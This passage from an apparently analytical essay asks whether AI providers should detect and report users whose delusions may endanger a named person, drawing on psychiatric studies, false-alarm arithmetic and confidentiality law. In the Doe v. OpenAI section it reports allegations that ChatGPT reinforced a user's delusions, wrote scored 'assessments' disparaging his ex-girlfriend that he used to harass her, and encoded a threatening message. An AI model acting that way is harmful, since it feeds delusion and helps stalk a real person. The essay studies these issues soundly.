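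The study compared delusional patients with other discharged patients, not with the general public, and the researchers accepted that a delusion can lead to violence in an individual case. They may also have missed a brief effect, because they interviewed patients about every ten weeks and a delusion present at one interview could have faded before the violence reported at the next. In 2014, Simone Ullrich, Robert Keers and Jeremy Coid reanalysed the MacArthur data, comparing beliefs and violence within the same ten-week period. They found that patients who thought others were spying on them, following them or plotting against them were more likely to commit serious violence if the belief made them angry.

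Coid, Ullrich and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2013 from the East London First Episode Psychosis Study. It covered 458 people in their first episode of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions or hallucinations. In the previous twelve months, 38% had been violent and 12% seriously violent. Delusions of persecution, of being spied on and of conspiracy were linked to serious violence through the anger they caused. Anger was the only emotion arising from delusions that was associated with more violence. But the researchers asked about the beliefs and the violence at the same time, so they could not show which came first.

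Surveys of the general population have given conflicting results about which psychotic experiences are linked to violence. *Paranoid Ideation and Violence* pooled seven surveys and found that paranoid thinking was the only psychotic experience still linked to violence after adjusting for other symptoms and disorders. *Psychotic Experiences and Risk of Violence Perpetration and Arrest* followed people over time and found that hallucinations predicted violence but delusions didn't.

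Psychosis explains few violent incidents, even among patients with a violent record. Jennifer Skeem and colleagues examined 305 violent incidents involving 100 former inpatients who had been violent repeatedly (Healio, 2015). Delusions or hallucinations seldom came before the violence (Psychiatric News, 2015), with a published figure of 12% of incidents. A 2022 review of 24 studies from 15 countries by Daniel Whiting and colleagues found that people with schizophrenia and related disorders were several times more likely than others to be violent. But in the studies based on official records, fewer than one in four of the men and one in twenty of the women with these disorders had committed a violent offence over periods as long as 35 years.

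On this evidence, a persecutory delusion alone is a poor guide to violence, but anger about the supposed persecution deserves attention. If Neil wrote that he was sick of letting Joanne get away with it, a reviewer would learn more from that than from his twentieth message about the tea. The researchers could interview their patients, but a provider has to infer anger from what a user types.

### Who the victims are and what raises the risk

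People with psychosis very rarely kill strangers. Olav Nielssen and colleagues (2011) pooled studies from several countries and estimated one such killing a year for every 14.3 million people in the population. Of the offenders they examined in detail, 64% had never received antipsychotic medication.

When patients in the MacArthur study were violent, their victims were mostly relatives and friends. *Informal Caregiving Relationships in Psychosis*, a review of violence towards family carers, cites an English study in which nearly 40% of first-episode patients were aggressive at first contact with services, and more than half of those were physically violent. Because these were first-episode patients, most had not yet received treatment when their families began to be at risk. An AI provider could therefore be reading messages from someone who has never seen a clinician.

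Relatives are also easy to reach. Moving out may have made Joanne safer by ending daily contact, but separation can be dangerous too, especially between partners. Both DeMeerleer and Colello killed after a relationship had ended.

The concern about Neil would be greater if he had hurt someone before, were drinking heavily, owned a weapon, or had stopped taking medication. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on mothers with psychosis who kill their children, attributes much of the extra violence among people with schizophrenia to drug and alcohol use. It also cites research in which people who acted on a delusion tended to be very sure of it, be distressed by it, and look for evidence that it was true. Neil has spent six weeks using his chatbot to look for evidence, but he should do the same if his sister is poisoning him. All these facts are common among people who never go on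 to hurt anyone, which matters greatly when a company is screening millions of users.

### What OpenAI knew in Doe v. OpenAI

A provider may have evidence beyond the user's messages. On 9 April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the conduct of her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. She alleges that OpenAI had warnings from its own safety system, from him and from her. Nearly all the public detail comes from the *Complaint* (2026) by her law firm, Edelson PC, and no court has tested it at trial. Doe had not seen the man's chat logs when she sued. She relied on ChatGPT reports he had sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, and emails to OpenAI on which he had blind-copied her.

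According to Doe, GPT-4o persuaded the man that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When she urged him to see a professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him as "a level 10 in sanity". After she ended the relationship, ChatGPT allegedly wrote dozens of reports about her in the style of psychological assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

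Around 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for what it called "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and the same day the company said it had carefully reviewed the account and was upholding its decision. The next day it told him the deactivation was a mistake, apologised and restored his access. Doe alleges that a human member of the safety team decided to restore the account despite chat logs naming people the user was stalking.

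That allegation has gaps. Doe had not read the logs, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what set off the flag. A flag for mass-casualty weapons is a good reason to examine an account closely but weak evidence of danger to a former girlfriend, and a reviewer checking for weapons could have overlooked her. Doe also claims that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when the reviewer looked at it. Her evidence is a screenshot the user sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks later, so those conversations may not have existed in August.

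The second title may also be less sinister than it looks. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. A list of files the man sent to OpenAI supports this, since it includes one about fetal asphyxiation from maternal sleep apnea. "Violence list expansion" is harder to explain innocently, but the title alone doesn't show what was said in the conversation.

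OpenAI received clearer evidence about Doe within days of restoring the account. The man wrote to its Trust and Safety Team to demand his paid subscription back and included a link to a ChatGPT report that scored Doe's behaviour and gave her full name. On 31 August the company told him to make sure he had logged into the right account. He answered that it was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read them.

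On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the reports, and said that ChatGPT was making his delusions worse and his behaviour less predictable. She asked for a permanent ban and offered more documents. OpenAI replied the next day, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling" and saying that the company was reviewing it. Doe says she heard nothing more.

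His open threats came later. On 30 December he left a voicemail saying he had no idea whether someone had put her "6 feet under", and the next day he left another suggesting she might not walk away "with your legs intact". A week later he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" OpenAI could not have known about these messages unless someone reported them. But Doe alleges that on 31 December he also used ChatGPT to convert a message into Base64, a common way of encoding text, and sent it to her and her family. The message said she had disappeared and he had no evidence she was alive.

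Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and ordered him committed to a mental health facility. The state took too long to transfer him from jail, and on 8 April the court dismissed the charges and ordered his release.

Doe's notice in November is the strongest part of her case. OpenAI did not have to predict violence to act on it, because its rules already prohibited harassment and it could have searched the user's account for her name. If the allegations are true, leaving the account alone is hard to defend. Her case for a duty to warn her is weaker, because she already knew the user was stalking her and had reported it to the company herself. But she did not know what his conversations contained, and anyone else he had named in them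 may have known nothing.

### Negligent entrustment and the restraining order

The first claim in Doe's complaint is negligent entrustment, the rule that makes people liable for lending a car to a friend they know is drunk. The rule doesn't require the lender to have a special relationship with the pedestrian the friend hits. Doe argues that OpenAI gave ChatGPT back to a man it knew, or should have known, was likely to use it dangerously, and let him keep using it after she complained. The claim suits the facts well because it faults OpenAI for continuing to supply him, so Doe doesn't have to show that the company should have telephoned anyone. But courts developed the rule for things like cars and guns, and OpenAI can argue that it provides a service.

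In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, Volokh is sceptical of most of Doe's claims. Her harm appears to be emotional distress without physical injury, which negligence law compensates only in a narrow range of cases, and he thinks liability for what a chatbot writes could violate the First Amendment. He suggests that a libel claim might do better, because ChatGPT allegedly made false and damaging statements about her. This seems right about the reports, but a libel claim would do little for a named person endangered by what the user was planning.

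The day after she sued, Doe asked for an emergency order to keep the man off OpenAI's products and require the company to tell her if he tried to return (Edelson PC, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order*, 2026). She also asked that OpenAI notify the police and any other potential victims it found in the logs, and give her the logs themselves. OpenAI had agreed to suspend the account and take some steps against new ones, but not to the rest.

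On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The company said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with its reply to Doe in November, unless by "the situation" it meant the user's release.

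OpenAI objected at the hearing that barring someone from all use of ChatGPT would restrict his freedom of speech. Volokh shared the concern, particularly because the man was not a party to the case and nobody spoke for him. But he saw no constitutional problem if OpenAI chose to cut the man off itself. A company can therefore avoid this problem by acting promptly on a good complaint, before a judge has to compel it.

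The suspension didn't end the danger. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reported that, according to one of Doe's lawyers, the man had threatened her again since his release and OpenAI could help determine where he was and what he was planning.

### Notice from the victim or the family

A report like Doe's gives the named person's side of the story, which the transcript lacks. It may also reveal violence, threats or a court order that the user has never mentioned. Relatives can provide the same information. When a close relative tells a therapist about a patient's threat, California already treats it as if the patient had told the therapist directly (Ewing v. Goldstein), and there is no obvious reason for an AI provider to take a relative's report less seriously.

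The provider can also check a report against its own records. If Joanne wrote that her brother was using the chatbot to build a case against her, a reviewer would need only a few minutes to find the six weeks of messages about tea. Together, her report and the messages would be much better evidence than either would be alone.

But a provider shouldn't treat every complaint as proof. A stalker could report his victim's account to cut her off from a source of advice, or to learn from the company's reply that she has been writing about him. Reviewers can protect her by confirming nothing to the complainant until they have checked his story against the record. They also shouldn't require an explicit threat before investigating. Doe described seven months of stalking by a man who was losing touch with reality. She had been waiting almost seven weeks for an answer by the time he threatened to harm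 her legs.

### When the accusation is true

Victims of stalking and abuse also name a persecutor. They describe someone who watches them, knows where they have been and has turned their friends against them, and they may be frightened, sleepless and angry. Psychiatrists call mistaking a true claim for a delusion the Martha Mitchell effect, after the wife of President Nixon's attorney general. People dismissed her claims of illegal activity by Nixon's circle as signs of mental illness, but the Watergate investigations later showed that she was right about much of it.

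Research suggests that most accusations of stalking deserve belief. Lorraine Sheridan and Eric Blaauw (2004) examined 357 reports of stalking and, after setting aside uncertain cases, judged 11.5% to be false. Most of the people who made false reports were deluded. In a 2015 study of self-described victims, Sheridan and David James compared people who blamed an organised group with people who blamed one individual. They judged all 128 of the group cases likely to be delusional, but only about 4% of the others. The researchers judged written accounts without independently investigating each one, so they may have misclassified some people.

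This finding makes escalation policies harder to design, because an accusation against one named person gives the provider an identifiable victim but is also more likely to be true. A user who blames many strangers and an organization is more likely to be deluded, but the provider then has no particular person to protect.

People also often dispute whether a belief is a delusion. In his lawsuit, James Gates treats his wife's belief that he was abusive as a delusion that ChatGPT fuelled, according to Law360, but while she was typing, ChatGPT could not check whether the belief was true.

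If a provider mistakes a true report for a delusion, a warning could be disastrous. Suppose a woman correctly tells a chatbot that her former husband is tracking her, and says she plans to leave town. If the provider called him to say that a user has hostile beliefs about him, he would learn that she knows, and perhaps that she is about to leave. Police who arrived expecting a deluded woman might also be slower to believe her the next time she called.

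### Three users and the same ten messages

Ruth, Helen and Sam are invented users who each send a chatbot the same ten messages over a fortnight. They first ask how to tell whether someone has been inside a locked house. In the next three messages, they say that the kitchen window was open, that Martin still has a key, and that he seems to know where they have been. In the four after that, they mention a grey car outside the office, ask about tracking devices, complain that the police weren't interested, and say they aren't sleeping. In the ninth, they are furious that Martin is getting away with it. In the tenth, they ask what time his shift at the hospital ends.

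Ruth is deluded. Martin gave back his key a year ago and now lives abroad. When a garage searches her car and finds nothing, she decides that the mechanic is working for him. Helen is telling the truth. The same search of her car finds a tracker, which the police trace to Martin's bank card. Sam is writing a thriller. In his eleventh message, he asks the chatbot to make the ninth message angrier and to move the grey car to chapter two.

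The tracker confirms Helen's story, but finding no tracker would not have disproved it, because Martin could have been following her through her phone. Ruth's reaction is more revealing than the search result, because she now believes the mechanic is part of the plot. Martin's being abroad would count heavily against her belief, but a chatbot could learn that only if she mentioned it or someone else reported it.

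In Sam's case, it would help to know whether Martin exists. A request to edit a chapter is good evidence that he doesn't, but not conclusive, because a user can claim to be writing fiction to get help with a real attack. People also fantasise about real acquaintances without meaning to harm them. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, wrote online about kidnapping and eating women he knew, including his wife, and looked one of them up in a police database. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and in 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that prosecutors had not proved anything beyond fantasy.

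These facts don't show whether Martin is in danger. Ruth may only want to change her locks. Helen, whose beliefs about him are all correct, may have bought a gun and decided to meet him in the hospital car park. To find out, the chatbot would need to learn why each of them wants to know when his shift ends. Helen might reasonably want to collect her belongings while he is at work, but she could ask the police to go with her and wouldn't need to know his hours.

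The chatbot can ask that question before it says anything about Martin's shifts. Meanwhile, it can suggest that the user have the car and phone checked, keep a dated record and contact a stalking helpline. This advice is sound for Helen, harmless to Ruth and usable in Sam's book.

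## False alarms and the arithmetic of rare violence

Ruth, Helen and Sam sent identical messages for very different reasons, and a careful human reader could still misjudge all three. A provider with a billion users has to leave the first reading to software. Serious attacks are so rare that most of the people flagged by even very accurate software would never have hurt anyone.

### A worked example

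A detector's sensitivity is the share of real attackers it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless people it doesn't flag. Judging its accuracy requires both, because a detector that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity but be useless.

The example below combines two published figures with three assumptions.

1. A billion people use the chatbot each week. This is a round number, and OpenAI has passed a billion active users, according to CTV News.
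2. Of these, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which makes 700,000 people. The percentage is an estimate from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).
3. A tenth of them name a persecutor, which leaves 70,000. This is an assumption.
4. One in 10,000 of those will seriously attack the named person within a year, which makes seven attackers. This is also an assumption, and it sets the base rate.
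5. The detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. This assumption is generous.

The detector flags about six of the seven attackers. It also flags 1% of the other 69,993 people, which is about 700 false alarms. The positive predictive value is therefore 6.3 divided by 706, or 0.9%, which means that 111 of every 112 people it flags would not have attacked anyone.

The general formula, with every quantity written as a fraction, is:

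positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in a footnote to its estimate, comparing its detection of unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

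### Changing the assumptions

| Change to the example | Attackers | Attackers flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6.3 | 700 | 0.9% |
| 1.2 billion users | 8.4 | 7.6 | 840 | 0.9% |
| Sensitivity of 50% | 7 | 3.5 | 700 | 0.5% |
| Specificity of 90% | 7 | 6.3 | 6,999 | 0.09% |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 7 | 6.3 | 70 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 attack | 70 | 63 | 699 | 8% |
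| 1 in 100 attack | 700 | 630 | 693 | 48% |

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. This uncertainty doesn't affect the predictive value, because the number of users changes how many flags the provider has to deal with but not the share of them that are real.

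The same is true of the 0.07%, fortunately, because that figure is uncertain. OpenAI called it an initial estimate that might change materially. It covers possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it presumably includes some people who are well, and it leaves out anyone whose persecutory belief doesn't look like either condition. Researchers still use it. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites it as background to its tests.

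The predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows for chatbot users. In 2010 Olav Nielssen and Matthew Large pooled studies of killings by people with psychosis and estimated one homicide a year for about every 9,000 treated patients, close to the one in 10,000 assumed here. Before treatment, they estimated about one homicide for every 630 people who came to services with a first episode. If that rate applied to the 70,000, the predictive value would be about 12%.

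A wider definition of the outcome would raise the rate further. In the East London study, 12% of first-episode patients had been seriously violent in the previous year. But those patients were ill enough to need a specialist service, and the study counted violence against anybody. A provider trying to protect named persons would be dealing with users whose symptoms are milder and less certain, and with only one possible victim for each user.

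In the example, the detector also runs only once, whereas a provider would run it continuously. If it checked the same 70,000 people every week and its mistakes were independent from week to week, it would wrongly flag about 28,000 of them at least once in a year. The real number would probably be lower because the detector would tend to flag the same people repeatedly, but a specificity of 99% is less impressive when the test is repeated every week.

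### How likely the danger must be

The provider may still have reason to respond to the flags despite their low predictive value. People evacuate buildings for fire alarms that are nearly always false, because leaving is a minor inconvenience and staying could be fatal.

Let p be the chance that the danger is real, B the expected gain from escalating when it is real, and C the cost of escalating when it isn't. On average, escalating is worth pB − (1 − p)C, and doing nothing is worth zero. Escalating is therefore better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

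p > C / (B + C)

B depends on how likely the step is to work. Suppose that a killing is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit, and that a visit to a real attacker prevents one killing in twenty. If C is 1, B is 1,000/20, or 50, and the police should visit only when p is above about 2%. The detector's flag gives a p of only 0.9%, so it doesn't justify a visit.

A human check has a much lower threshold. Suppose a trained reviewer recognises 80% of the real cases and dismisses 95% of the false ones. A review protects people only through the police visit it may lead to, so B falls to 80% of 50, or 40. C falls much further, to 0.06. A mistaken review intrudes on the user's privacy and takes a little staff time, which together are, say, a hundredth as bad as a mistaken police visit, and it has a one in twenty chance of sending the police to a harmless person. The threshold for review is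 then about 0.15%, and the probability that a flagged case is real is well above that.

Once the reviewer has read all 706 conversations, about five real cases and 35 false ones remain. The chance that a remaining case is real rises from 0.9% to nearly 13%, above the 2% needed for a police visit. This assumes that the reviewer notices things the software missed, because a reviewer who relied on the same signs as the software would also approve its false alarms.

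The result depends heavily on how well police visits work. If a visit prevented only one killing in 200, B would be 5, the threshold would rise to 17%, and the provider shouldn't call the police even after the review. The visit to Poddar didn't prevent the killing, but we can't tell from one case which figure is closer to the truth.

The formula also adds Joanne's possible gain to Neil's possible loss as if both fell to the same person. Many people think it is worse to harm an innocent person than to fail to protect one. They can still use the formula, but they should give C more weight and accept a higher threshold. The comparison with doing nothing is too simple when the provider has a gentler option. If refusing to look up Joanne's address already removes much of the danger, B should include only the protection that the police would add.

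OpenAI does use stages of this kind. After the first human review, and before any call to the police, it investigates a limited number of cases in more detail using structured criteria. The company hasn't published the probability at which it moves a case from one stage to the next. Its 200 or so referrals in the third quarter of 2026 are about one per six million weekly users, so it clearly isn't forwarding raw flags to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier total for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to estimate the predictive value.

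Reviewing also depends on having enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to examine. With such a backlog, each false alarm may delay the review of a real case.

### How well people and instruments predict violence

A specificity of 99% is far beyond what clinicians have achieved, even with much better information than a provider has. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled 73 samples covering nearly 25,000 people. Each person had been assessed for risk with a structured instrument, usually a checklist of facts such as previous convictions, and about 24% went on to offend. The instruments designed to predict violence had a sensitivity of 92% but a specificity of only 36%. In the median sample, 41% of the people they rated as dangerous went on to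 be violent.

Those instruments were used where base rates were high. Among the 70,000 users in the example, an instrument with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag nearly 45,000 people to find six attackers.

Newer tools do somewhat better. Fazel's group developed one called OxMIV for patients with severe mental illness, and in 2023 Daniel Whiting and colleagues tested it on 1,145 people referred to two British services for early psychosis. Within a year, 11% had been violent. The tool identified 71% of those people and correctly cleared 66% of the rest. Of the people it flagged, 22% were violent. Clinicians who assessed the same patients without the tool identified only 40% of the violent ones but correctly cleared 89% of the others.

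By the same arithmetic, about 32% of the patients the clinicians worried about became violent, so their warnings were more often right than the tool's. But the clinicians also missed more than half of the violent patients. Whether the tool or the clinicians did better depends on B and C. A service deciding whom to offer extra appointments should probably prefer the tool, because an unnecessary appointment does little harm. A service deciding whom to report to the police might reasonably prefer the clinicians.

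In the Swedish records on which Fazel's group first validated OxMIV, only about 1% of patients committed a violent crime within a year. Because of this low base rate, here too, only about 11% of the patients the tool flagged went on to commit one, although its specificity was 94%, far higher than in Britain.

A provider would struggle to match even these results. OxMIV relies on facts such as a patient's criminal record and history of drug use, and Neil hasn't told the chatbot about either. The provider does have his messages from three in the morning, which no clinician in these studies had, but researchers would have to test whether such records predict violence.

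### How well language models flag violent messages

Spotting a violent thought in a message is easier than predicting an attack, because the evidence is already in the text. Language models still make many mistakes at it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash flagged 133 messages as violent, and Moore and colleagues confirmed only 82 of them (62%). The model did better with suicidal thoughts, where the researchers confirmed 69 of 81 (85%).

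The researchers had tried to avoid false alarms. The model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted the description, using the three preceding messages as context, and the researchers counted a message as showing violent thoughts only if it scored at least nine. They had revised the model's instructions many times, partly because it had trouble distinguishing role-play from what participants meant, a difficulty Sam's thriller would also cause.

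The logs contained 391,562 messages, and only 51 of the model's flags were wrong. Even if users wrote just a quarter of those messages, the model's specificity was above 99.9%. Yet more than a third of its flags were wrong, because violent messages were so rare.

The share of mistakes would probably be higher among ordinary users, because violent messages are presumably rarer among them than in this sample. The researchers checked every message the model flagged for violence but could not check every message it didn't flag, so the 62% doesn't measure how many violent thoughts it missed. Even a confirmed violent thought is far from proof that the person will attack anyone.

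### What a false alarm costs

A police visit can cause harm. The Washington Post recorded fatal police shootings in the United States for a decade from 2015 and found signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed. That doesn't give the risk of any one visit, since most end without injury. But someone who believes that people are trying to kill him would find it hard to stay calm when armed officers arrive. If Neil had never meant to hurt Joanne, the visit might also convince him that she had turned the police against him, and so make him more likely to hurt her.

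Detention carries its own risks. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied people whom doctors in the Pittsburgh area evaluated for involuntary admission. Some doctors admitted patients much more readily than others, so the researchers could compare similar patients who were treated differently. Among patients whom some doctors would have admitted and others sent home, admission nearly doubled both the chance of a violent crime charge within three months and the chance of death by suicide or overdose. The finding doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would admit, but an AI provider's doubtful cases are likely to resemble the ones doctors disagreed on.

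A 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's government. According to Rijo, the authorities accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. A court released him in August 2026 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is reasonable whether or not the accusation is true, because investigators can't tell from the user's messages alone whether he proposed an idea or was responding to one.

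In *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she went, and he planned to wait in the car park of a sports facility, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also told ChatGPT that he owned several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Even with the guilty plea, nobody may ever know whether the case was a false alarm, because the arrest might have prevented the attack.

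Given what it knew, OpenAI was plainly right to report him. A named target, a date, a place and a method put the probability of violence far above any sensible threshold for calling the police, and he might have been lying to his lawyer or to ChatGPT about the guns. His case shows that a provider can make the right decision without anyone learning what would have happened otherwise.

People can suffer lasting harm even when the police quickly clear them. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company reported him and closed his account. The police concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google would not restore the account, and he lost his phone number and years of emails and photographs. An investigator could not reach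 him because Google had cut off both his phone and his email. A user wrongly flagged as violent could lose the same things, as well as a job or the right to see his children. It would do further harm if he or other users then stopped confiding in the chatbot.

### Reports under New York's SAFE Act

New York has tried compulsory reporting on a large scale. Its SAFE Act, a gun control law passed in January 2013 after the Sandy Hook school shooting, requires mental health professionals to report any patient they judge likely to cause serious harm to themselves or others. A county official reviews each report and, if the official agrees, passes the patient's details to the state, which checks whether the patient has a gun licence. The patient can lose the licence and be unable to get another for up to five years. Clinicians need not report if they think doing so would increase the danger to a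 potential victim.

By October 2014 clinicians had filed more than 41,000 reports, and the state's database listed about 34,500 people, according to an investigation by Anemona Hartocollis for The New York Times. Fewer than 300 of them had a gun permit. For more than 99% of the people in the database, the state had collected sensitive information about their mental health but had no permit to revoke.

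This isn't a false positive rate, because the figures don't measure how many people later hurt themselves or someone else, and many of the reports probably concerned suicidal patients. Most of New York required no licence for an ordinary rifle or shotgun at the time, so some of the others may have owned guns that the check could not find. The database could also stop someone from getting a licence later. But the law gives a fair idea of what happens when clinicians have to report under a broad standard. They reported tens of thousands of people, and the main remedy was irrelevant to nearly all of them.

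The county reviews were supposed to filter out weak reports but filtered out very few. One county's mental health commissioner told the newspaper that he scrutinised every name at first, but began approving whatever the hospitals sent after he realised that he would never examine the patients himself. A provider's reviewers could easily do the same. In the worked example, the review raises the chance that a report reflects real danger from 0.9% to nearly 13%, but that chance stays at 0.9% if the reviewer approves everything.

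### Missed cases and better evidence

Joanne could fairly object that this focus on false alarms favours the people who might hurt her. If the provider ignores a flag and Neil kills her, that is a much worse error than an unnecessary visit. The formula supports her objection, since failing to act when p is above the threshold is as much a mistake as acting when p is below it. Lior's proposed duty could start with the most serious and credible threats, where p is likely to be highest.

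Professionals miss many cases. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Some of those judgements were surely careless, but rare deaths will often come from the low-risk group even when staff assess everyone well, because that group contains so many more people.

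Assessors also miss some cases because they look at each event separately. The same researchers describe a Home Office analysis of domestic homicides. In six reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some cases the police had assessed only the current incident.

Chatbots have a similar weakness. Peart and colleagues wrote scripts in which a user seeking everyday help mentioned five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either together in one message or scattered over 21 turns. Support workers had defined a good reply beforehand. GPT-5.5 and three other models met that standard in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were scattered. Two Claude models met it in 59% to 87% of conversations with scattered signs, so the weakness isn't inevitable.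 The study tested how models reply, and none of its scenarios involved violence towards a named person. Still, software that judged Neil's messages one at a time would probably miss him for the same reason.

Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. In the worked example, the detector flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else, so a flag is 90 times as likely for an attacker. The flag therefore multiplies the odds of real danger by 90, from about 1:10,000 to 90:10,000. If the provider also receives a complaint from the named person, and such complaints are 20 times as common when the user is dangerous, the odds rise to 1,800:10,000 and p is about 15%.

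For this to work, the second piece of evidence has to be independent of the first. Ten more messages about the tea would add little to the first twenty, but a letter from Joanne saying that Neil broke her wrist last spring would add a great deal. Without such a letter, his request for her address is a good reason for a reviewer to read the whole six weeks but a poor reason to send the police.

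## Confidentiality and what users would lose

A reviewer who reads all six weeks of Neil's messages will learn about his stomach, his sleep and the few people he still talks to. Little of this will help the reviewer judge whether Joanne is safe. If Neil is harmless, he has lost his privacy for nothing, and so have the hundreds of other harmless people the software flagged in the worked example.

### What protects a conversation with a chatbot

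Confidentiality is a duty not to pass on what someone has told you in trust. A therapist owes it to her patients, who can sue if she breaks it. Legal privilege is a right to withhold certain communications that a court could otherwise order someone to produce. The US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in Jaffee v. Redmond (1996), after a police officer shot a man dead and his family asked for the notes of the officer's counselling sessions. Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use and share information about people, whether or not anyone confided it.

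Neil's messages have little confidentiality beyond what his provider promises in its terms. HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, applies to health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, but not to an ordinary consumer chatbot. American law also has no established privilege for conversations with a chatbot. In United States v. Heppner (2026), a federal judge in New York held that lawyer-client privilege didn't protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his case. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to give conversations to the authorities. Data protection law gives users more protection, at least in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the whole conversation. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

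Users can also lose control of their conversations through a lawsuit that doesn't involve them. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over its use of the newspaper's articles, and in 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including deleted ones. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company's obligations under that order ended on 26 September 2025, but the newspaper still wanted OpenAI to keep some data from the preceding months.

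### Altman's case for an AI privilege

Sam Altman thinks the law should protect conversations with ChatGPT much better, and he compares them to conversations with a therapist. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*, quotes him telling a podcaster that if someone confides in ChatGPT and a lawsuit follows, "we could be required to produce that", which he called "very screwed up". Lior, by contrast, thinks this weak protection makes a duty to warn easier to justify.

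The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a privilege limits what can be disclosed in court, and a warning is given outside court, usually before any crime. Therapists have long had both a privilege and a duty to protect, and the Supreme Court noted in Jaffee that the privilege would have to give way if only the therapist's disclosure could avert a serious threat. Congress could therefore keep Neil's messages out of a lawsuit over his mother's will and still let the provider call the police about Joanne.

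OpenAI appears to want such a combination. It plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even the company can't ordinarily read them, while automated systems look for danger and pass only serious risks, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. Lior expects that companies with a duty to protect would do much the same. Most users would then never have a person read their messages, which is a gain. But the plan would protect Joanne poorly if reviewers couldn't read Neil's messages from earlier weeks.

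Altman's proposal would also serve his company's interests in court. The bank suing over Suzanne Adams's death is still trying to obtain the full chat history of her son, Soelberg. A privilege normally belongs to the person who confided, so Soelberg's estate could probably waive it, but Adams's estate could not.

Lior's argument has a different weakness. It measures confidentiality by what the law protects, not by what users think they are sharing. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to AI companies' police referrals. The theory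 judges a disclosure by the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. On that view, Neil could complain if a confidant reported that he was afraid of his tea, but hardly if the confidant reported a plan to kill his sister.

### What the law lets a provider disclose

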